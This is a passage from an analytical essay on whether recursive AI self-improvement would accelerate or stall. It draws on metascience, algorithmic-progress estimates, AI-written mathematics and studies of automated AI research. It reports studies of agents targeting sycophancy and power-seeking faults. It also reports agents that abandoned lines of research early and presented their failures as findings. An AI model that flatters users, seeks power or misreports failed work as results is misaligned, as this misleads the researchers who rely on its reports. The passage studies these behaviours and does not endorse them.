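Their measure, the CD index, assumes that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, dispute the finding but use the same definition:

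CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6 and B and R are each 2, the score is 0.4. The highest possible score is 1.

Holst and colleagues noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must then be zero. Most of these papers do have references that the databases failed to record. In a random sample of 100, 93 listed references in the original document. Papers without recorded references were a larger share of the older literature, so the average score would have fallen as record-keeping improved, even if science had not changed. Faulty charting software had also left 972,161 papers with the maximum score out of a chart in the 2023 study, though they remained in its analysis.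 When entries with no recorded references were excluded, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

The original team answered the critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They took the critics' dataset, left out every paper without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by about 15 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about a fifth of the records they could classify were not research. The dataset included editorials, obituaries and *Sushi For Dummies*, which would not normally have references.

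Some decline therefore seems real, though its size depends on how one treats bad records. But this is weak evidence that leaps have become rarer, because the index measures citation habits and the headline figure is an average. Wang and Barabási give a doubling time of twelve years for the scientific literature, which implies about fortyfold growth between 1945 and 2010. The share of disruptive papers could thus have fallen by nine-tenths while their yearly number quadrupled. Park and colleagues also mention several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-moving fields, including AI.

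### AI's changes of approach

AI researchers have changed their methods several times. For decades, most tried to write knowledge down by hand as symbols and rules. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and much of the field turned to deep learning, in which large networks learn from examples. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns which ones are relevant to each other. From 2024, developers released models trained by rewarding correct answers to tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expects another age of research from 2026.

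Even AlexNet improved measured performance less than its reputation suggests. The best error rate in the contest it won had been about 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16 percent. That is roughly four years' progress in one year, so AI Impacts did not record it as a jump of ten years or more. But two earlier results are weak evidence for a trend, and the four-year figure doesn't reflect how much further the new approach could improve.

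### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers need a common unit to compare large changes with small ones, and most use algorithmic efficiency. An early study of image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted a statistical model to a hundred systems and found that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling compute every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to more than 200 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, a gain of roughly 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

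Most later estimates are as high or higher. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, compares them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some researchers choose a level of capability and trace how the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Others fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date. Across both methods, central estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to about 20 each year. Ho's guess, which includes the later stages of training, is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

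The first method can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. The second method depends on its assumptions. The 2024 model assumed that all laboratories' methods were equally good at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. He accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the rate the model implied.

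Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year measure different things. Two are about the cost of training a model, and the third is about the cost of running one.

An efficiency figure may also leave out a leap altogether. Ho and colleagues report that better algorithms made programs for solving large planning problems 9 times as fast on one class of problem and 50 times as fast on another between about 2001 and 2020. The bigger advance was that the newer programs could solve many problems the older ones could not.

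### A few large changes or many small ones

A yearly rate doesn't show how many inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by swapping a small modern transformer's components for older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

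This was far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to the compute used in large training runs in 2023 and added estimates for other changes.

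| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

If we count the gains in doublings, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has come more in bursts than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may also depend on new architectures. This supports the breakthrough argument. But the second change was hardly a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Researchers had derived a formula from models that were too small, and others corrected it with larger experiments. A system that was only very good at refining existing methods could plausibly have made the same correction.

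Genewein and colleagues argue the opposite, that efficiency gains have come largely from many small changes and much less from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite earlier literature for this but report no experiment. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is more direct, but it rests on tiny models and an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Someone who had spent years tuning large LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap between them and transformers. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, which leaves room for many small improvements.

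Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word, with a fixed twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which this gain also grows with scale, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other. Correcting for this would give a few large changes an even bigger share.

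None of these experiments tested the effect of better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to data, because developers had replaced miscellaneous web pages with text, much of it machine-written, that closely matches the tasks they test. Millidge admits that he is relying mostly on experience, and suggests testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

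Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like that one. They trained small models using combinations of seven model designs from 2019 to 2025 and seven collections of text from the same years. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

The apparent conflict with Gundlach and colleagues may arise partly because the two teams started from different places. Patel and Han's oldest design was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the biggest leap came before their period began. They also scored models on mostly multiple-choice questions, where well-chosen data may help more than it does with plain text prediction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They add that the main value of better designs may have been to make huge training runs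 possible, which the factor of 3.7 doesn't reflect.

Training data improves mostly by accumulation. Researchers try a new filter, train a small model on the result, and keep the filter if the scores go up. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could do much of this by trial and error. If he is right, a self-improving system could make progress for some time without any new concepts. Such gains have a limit, however, because most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same stock of web pages.

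Seven years separated the transformer from the first models trained heavily on checkable tasks, and progress did not stop in between. Developers kept improving their data and designs and adding compute. This counts against the idea that a field must stand still between breakthroughs. It is weaker evidence that a self-improvement loop could keep progressing on a fixed stock of chips, because the loop would not have the extra compute.

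### A change in the slope

Millidge's main exception to his claim about data is the switch to training on checkable tasks, which he regards as a real algorithmic advance, though it too depended on good data. Forethought calls the switch probably the biggest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. A leap that big should show up in a broad measure of capability.

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The five-month gap is only weak evidence against a link, because a change in trend can't be dated exactly from scattered points. But developers were also changing their data and buying more chips, so the timing alone can't establish that reasoning models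 caused the speedup.

The size of the change is also hard to explain. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have produced. Under the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, that equals about 15 points on the index, or one year of progress at the new pace. A single gain of this size would raise the line once without changing its slope. For the line to stay steeper, developers must have kept getting more out of the new method, perhaps by using more compute on it each year, or something else must have helped.

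Lasting changes of slope have happened before. AI Impacts found that the output of books in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years after it. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. So a new approach can change the pace of a trend for years, and a long period of smooth growth is only weak evidence that this won't happen. Epoch's line has been roughly straight since the bend, which looks more like a single shift to a faster pace than a continuing acceleration.

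### How jumps can produce a smooth curve

Jumps in the parts of a technology can average out to steady overall progress if there are enough of them, as in Kurzweil's comparison with a gas. If a hundred equal inventions raised efficiency a thousandfold in ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 in a typical year. If only two inventions produced the same gain, efficiency would not improve at all in most years.

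A jump in one part of a system can also improve the whole much less than it improves that part. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, whose compute requirements add up. If both start out using the same amount of compute, making one a thousand times more efficient makes the whole system slightly less than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room left to improve. If a program already gets half of the performance its chips can theoretically deliver, that performance can at most double.

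The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that one big invention could produce a smooth curve of efficiency gains on its own. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and the compute in large training runs has grown steadily. They calculate that if transformers of the same design are trained with more and more compute in this way, their efficiency measured against an LSTM will rise by about 63 percent a year, although nobody has invented anything new. The same series shows no growth in efficiency when measured against a plain transformer.

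A forecaster who sees only the smooth curve can't tell whether it came from many independent inventions or from one invention and a growing supply of chips. If it came from many inventions, it should continue for as long as researchers keep finding them at the same rate. If it came from one invention and more chips, it should flatten when the chip supply stops growing, which matters for any self-improvement loop that has to run on fixed compute. Forethought adds that larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at a smaller scale, so forecasts based on past rates could be too low as well as too high.

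Smooth totals are still useful for forecasts over a year or two, as long as the inputs behind them keep growing as before. They are much less useful for predicting when the pace will change. Someone who extended Epoch's line in April 2024 would have predicted only about half of the rise that followed.

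## Whether AI systems can make conceptual breakthroughs

Human researchers devised the transformer, training on checkable tasks, and the other large changes described so far. A self-improving system would eventually have to make such changes itself or manage without them. By late 2026, AI systems had produced enough mathematics and AI research to give some evidence about whether they can make such changes. People discussing this question tend to conflate four different achievements.

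Solving a posed problem means answering a question that somebody else has stated precisely. Optimising means raising a score that somebody else has chosen, such as a model's marks on a test. Choosing a problem means deciding which question is worth the next six months of work. Inventing a concept means introducing an idea that changes which questions people can ask, as Lavoisier did with oxygen. The scientific revolutions Kuhn described depend on invented concepts, but most of the evidence about AI concerns solving posed problems and optimising scores, because those are much easier to grade.

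Solving an existing problem can also produce a new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois answered an old question about which equations can be solved with a formula, and the ideas he used grew into group theory. Someone has to read a solution to find out whether it contains a new concept.

### Posed problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that is now used to test AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

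Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a stricter test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 problems that he considered both interesting and hard from the 652 still open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

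Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

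Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three others only some of the time, and its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Astra seems able to solve a few hard problems almost every time, with repeated attempts adding only a few more. Much larger budgets might change that.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes the score too low. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

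The score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, in 372 groups, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. Most of the published results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated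 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious.

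OpenAI had released ten other results with Lean proofs in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computation needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters.

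These results are strong evidence that AI can cheaply solve posed problems that have defeated experts. The evidence that it can choose problems is weaker. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at the company seemed likely to have thought of them. If they are right, that matters more for this dispute than many more proofs would. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not published its prompts, and according to Infobae it did not respond when a magazine asked about this.

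In the best-known case, AI agents applied a human idea. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents found it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents used an approach called forcing, which Scientific American traces to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two other mathematicians have accused OpenAI of using their ideas and data, which the company denies. Either way, the agents took a human idea further than people had, which Kuhn would have called normal science, though of a very high order.

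New concepts may also lie unnoticed in the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mathematicians can't build on an idea they can't follow, but other AI systems perhaps could, so the idea might still be useful inside an automated loop.

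### AI research with a score to raise

Studies of AI research are more directly relevant to self-improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten known faults in how AI models behave, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and power-seeking (taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage). For each fault, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public tests.

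Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

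This comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck accounts for some of the lead. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

The agents mostly reused methods they had read about. Ninety-eight percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work from 2023. For reducing power-seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, a standard technique. Scores kept rising even though the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly.

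An AI judge rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, and the agents' methods scored 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge considered novel enough, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In separate simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy. An AI judge's rating of novelty may have little to do with conceptual advance, but the agents' conformity seems to be partly a tendency that developers can change.

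One smaller trial came close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to expose the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72 percent. The trial was still optimisation, because Chen and colleagues chose how to score the model and let the agent change only the data.

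### AI research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 harder problems, the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One concerned the personas that a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

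The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the original papers were well placed to grade the agents' work. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, a further budget for chips, and access to the web and several AI reviewing tools.

The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

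Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist, although it still had more than 100 hours left. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. On Kuhn's account, repeated failure drives scientists to look for a new idea, but these agents reported their failures as findings.

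Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found nearly all the same faults. But two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they disclose. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the claim that no detector could exist. Both Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

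AI has done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But peer review is inconsistent, and according to figures that Kirgis and colleagues cite, about half the papers that NeurIPS accepts would be rejected if the conference repeated its review.

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the proposals of experienced researchers in one study and failed badly in the other. The most important difference is probably that only the first study had a reliable score. With such a score, an agent can start from a mediocre idea, try a hundred variations and keep the best, whereas without one it must judge for itself whether an idea is wrong or was only poorly tested.

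AI reviewers might supply the missing score. The program that the agents used to review their own work never accepted a draft, which suggests that recognising weak research may be easier for AI than producing good research. If so, developers could train agents to satisfy such a reviewer. But both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether the program would recognise a good one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Training agents to satisfy a fallible reviewer could make this problem worse.

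### Narrow progress without broad progress

If AI is much better at some parts of research than others, a single measure of capability could hide how a self-improvement loop behaves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while the broad capability that matters to the economy grew more and more slowly.

The growth of broad capability depends on how much each gain in efficiency raises it. Suppose the growth exponent p for efficiency is 1.2. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate has roughly quadrupled. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency falls by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent rise in efficiency. Over the same period, that elasticity drops to about an eighth of its starting value. The growth rate of broad capability is the product of this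 elasticity and the growth rate of efficiency, so it halves even though efficiency growth has accelerated throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow acceleration could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI systems to surpass people at improving algorithms, while other skills need data that developers don't have. They expect it to include other work that is easy to check, such as programming and many parts of mathematics. OpenAI's manuscripts fit that description well, but they would also fit the early stages of a broad acceleration, so they are weak evidence for which is happening.

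### Growth spurts

The loop itself is in trouble if AI research needs an ability that the systems lack. Cunningham and colleagues' example of two processes whose compute requirements add up shows what would happen then. Because efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole, A₂ is the efficiency of a part AI can improve, and A₁ is the efficiency of a part it can't. Suppose A₁ is fixed at 100 and A₂ starts at 1. At first, the part AI can improve uses 99 percent of the compute, so it looks like an ideal target.

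| A₂ | A | Gain in A from the last tenfold rise in A₂ | Share of compute used by the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | – | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 times | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 5.5 times | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.1 times | 99% |

A can stop accelerating long before it nears its ceiling of 100. Suppose the rate at which AI improves A₂ has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to A₂ itself and 0.8 with respect to A, since a more efficient system is a better researcher. The total elasticity starts at almost 1.3, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But as A₂ rises, each further percentage gain in A₂ raises A by a smaller percentage. On these numbers, A stops accelerating when A₂ reaches 20, although the part that AI can't improve still uses only a sixth of the compute. A₂ keeps accelerating until it reaches 60, so people who monitored only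 A₂ wouldn't see that A had stopped accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verifying an improvement takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as in designing new architectures. An automated search that relied on quick, small tests would have undervalued the transformer, for example, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

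One spurt can also set up another. Suppose A₂ has reached 10,000, and somebody then finds a new method that raises A₁ from 100 to 1,000. Overall efficiency jumps from 99 to 909, because the earlier gains in A₂ now take effect. A loop that appears to have stalled could therefore need only one new idea, from a person or a machine, to make a large advance.

In a note for METR, two members of Cunningham's team list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle. For example, systems might improve only at research or only at certain algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

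### Whether new concepts would follow

On the sceptical view, AI will keep improving whatever a computer can easily check, but people will still have to make the conceptual advances. The blogger technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, suspects that current systems are especially good at exploiting existing paradigms where feedback is plentiful, and is less sure that they can create new ones. If that is right, self-improvement would proceed in spurts, each followed by a wait for a human discovery.

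Optimists can reply that a good concept usually raises some score eventually. The transformer gained acceptance partly because it beat older networks at translation. An automated search could try thousands of unusual designs and find a better one without understanding why it worked, and researchers or later AI systems could then work out the principle. technologik also allows that self-improvement may be the way out of a paradigm, and expects some version of this in the coming decade, at first through researchers and agents working together.

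The evidence favours the sceptics for the systems of mid-2026. It is much weaker for later systems, because nobody has yet repeated the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues across several generations of models, though the team plans to run more such experiments with newer models.

The sceptical reading would be in serious doubt if agents worked on dozens of unpublished questions and regularly produced papers that experts accepted without knowing which ones came from AI. It would be even stronger evidence if agents proposed a new architecture without a human hint, rival laboratories adopted it, and its advantage grew with scale. Proofs of more posed problems would be weak evidence unless mathematicians found new ideas in them and used those ideas elsewhere. Company reports that AI does most of their research would not be enough either, because an agent can do nearly all the work on a project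 whose central idea came from a person.

The optimistic reading would be less plausible if scores in mathematics and programming kept rising through several generations of models while experts kept rejecting the agents' answers to open-ended questions. It would also be less plausible if automated research kept improving data filters and software speed but never the models' underlying design. A few years without a new concept would not settle the question, since human researchers have also gone that long between large changes.

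## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows

A self-improving system could have all the concepts it needs and still slow down if each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists have measured this effect in human research, and most of the quantitative case for a stall relies on their findings.

### Research productivity

Jones, the economist whose equation modellers use for the self-improvement loop, co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* with Bloom and colleagues (2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It therefore measures research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of people working to improve it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

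The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell 6 to 7 percent a year over that period. Similarly, yields of major crops grew fairly steadily from the 1960s, while research on better seeds grew several-fold.

According to MIT Sloan, research effort on new drugs rose by 6 percent a year while productivity, measured by approvals, fell by 3.5 percent a year. For cancer, Bloom and his co-authors measured productivity by comparing the years of life saved with the number of studies published. Productivity had fallen since the 1970s by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all studies and 4.8 when they counted only clinical trials. But it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas can get easier to find before they get harder.

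People argue a lot about what these findings mean, but in the OECD review *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy sees considerable agreement about the data. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that applied the same method outside the United States and reached the same conclusion.

Growth of this kind lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. Suppose that the chip industry had frozen its research staff when density was doubling every two years, and that research output is proportional to staff. After about 15 years, a doubling would take four years, and after 30 years it would take six. Over those 30 years, density would rise about 300-fold, compared with about 33,000-fold at the original pace. Improvement would continue indefinitely, but so much more slowly that people used to the original pace would probably call it a stall.

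The slowdown comes sooner in fields where effort had been growing faster. If research effort had been doubling every year, the technology's growth rate would halve within a year and a half of the freeze.

### Losses and gains that both compound

Thorstad cites this evidence and some older figures against the singularity hypothesis. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that even small losses of productivity compound over the many rounds of improvement an intelligence explosion would need.

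Each doubling of chip density made further progress about 14 percent harder, so after ten doublings it was nearly four times as hard.

But an automated workforce also grows with each gain in efficiency. After ten doublings, a fully automated company could run about a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips. If ideas in AI got harder to find only as fast as ideas in chip-making did, that larger workforce would face problems four times as hard, so progress would speed up a great deal.

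In Jones's equation, falling research productivity is therefore compatible with accelerating growth. Productivity falls whenever β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is above zero, but growth in the fully automated loop slows only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is below 1. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so r for chips was roughly 5. Moore's law is one of Thorstad's main examples of declining research productivity, yet in this model its returns were well above the threshold for acceleration. The chip estimate doesn't establish r for AI research, but it does mean that an 18-fold fall in productivity is not enough on its own to infer a stall.

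The result for the American economy as a whole is the opposite. Bloom and his co-authors estimate β at about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.3. Each doubling of the economy's productivity would then make further progress nearly nine times as hard, and doubling the workforce would fall far short of offsetting that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the historical record is a poor guide because it comes from researchers whose brains did not improve. The chip designers of 2014 had much the same brains as those of 1971, so their industry could increase its effort mainly by hiring. A self-improving system would also become a better researcher with each success, and might find improvements that no number of weaker researchers would.

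This is a good reason not to assume that automated research will follow the human record. But human researchers did improve in one respect. Chip designers in 2014 had far better computers and design software than their predecessors, and their research productivity fell anyway. Thorstad explicitly limits his claim to how much progress a fixed amount of research brings, not how much research AI systems could supply. He and Yudkowsky could each be right about their half of the problem, and whether the loop stalls depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its productivity falls.

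### Chollet's finite pool of discoveries

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, argued more broadly in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science advances linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

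He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. On the whole, the scientists didn't rate recent discoveries much more highly than older ones.

Chollet illustrates the cause with a simulation of an imaginary field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the most important set of remaining discoveries they can make with the same fixed amount of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

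He calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential falls by the same percentage at every step, and these figures fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. The simulation does show that early researchers take the best discoveries, but it only weakly supports any particular rate of decline after that.

His model of a self-improving AI nevertheless assumes that the value of successive discoveries declines exponentially. If each discovery is worth 20 percent less than the one before, all of them together can never be worth more than five times the first. In the model, the AI's speed depends on this total, so its speed levels off as new discoveries add less and less. Its rate of progress therefore falls towards zero, "like that of a frustrated grad student".

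The stall follows from the assumption, much as it did in Chalmers's series of halving gains. Chollet concedes that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. He also expects new paradigms to make new discoveries possible, but he models paradigms as another finite pool, so progress still stalls.

His claim about linear progress also depends on how progress is measured. He thought algorithms had become only a few times better since the 1960s, whereas estimates for language models alone put the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at thousands of times. If scientific understanding behaves like a chess rating, it could grow linearly while people's ability to use it grew exponentially.

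In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet added that once one part of a system improves, another part becomes the limit. A faster processor, for example, speeds up a program only until the program spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In a published reply, Yudkowsky again stressed how little human brains had changed over the period Chollet described.

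The bottleneck argument is too broad, because it would suggest that nothing complicated can improve for long. Computers have improved for decades because engineers moved on to memory once processors were fast enough. The argument is stronger where the loop can't improve the limiting part at all, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### Naam's square law

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. He pointed out that computational chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet still find large molecules hard to simulate. Even their fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work when the problem doubles in size.

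In a passage that Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of the intelligence sought. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If the AI can do twice the work, it can reach an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 percent of its own intelligence of 2.

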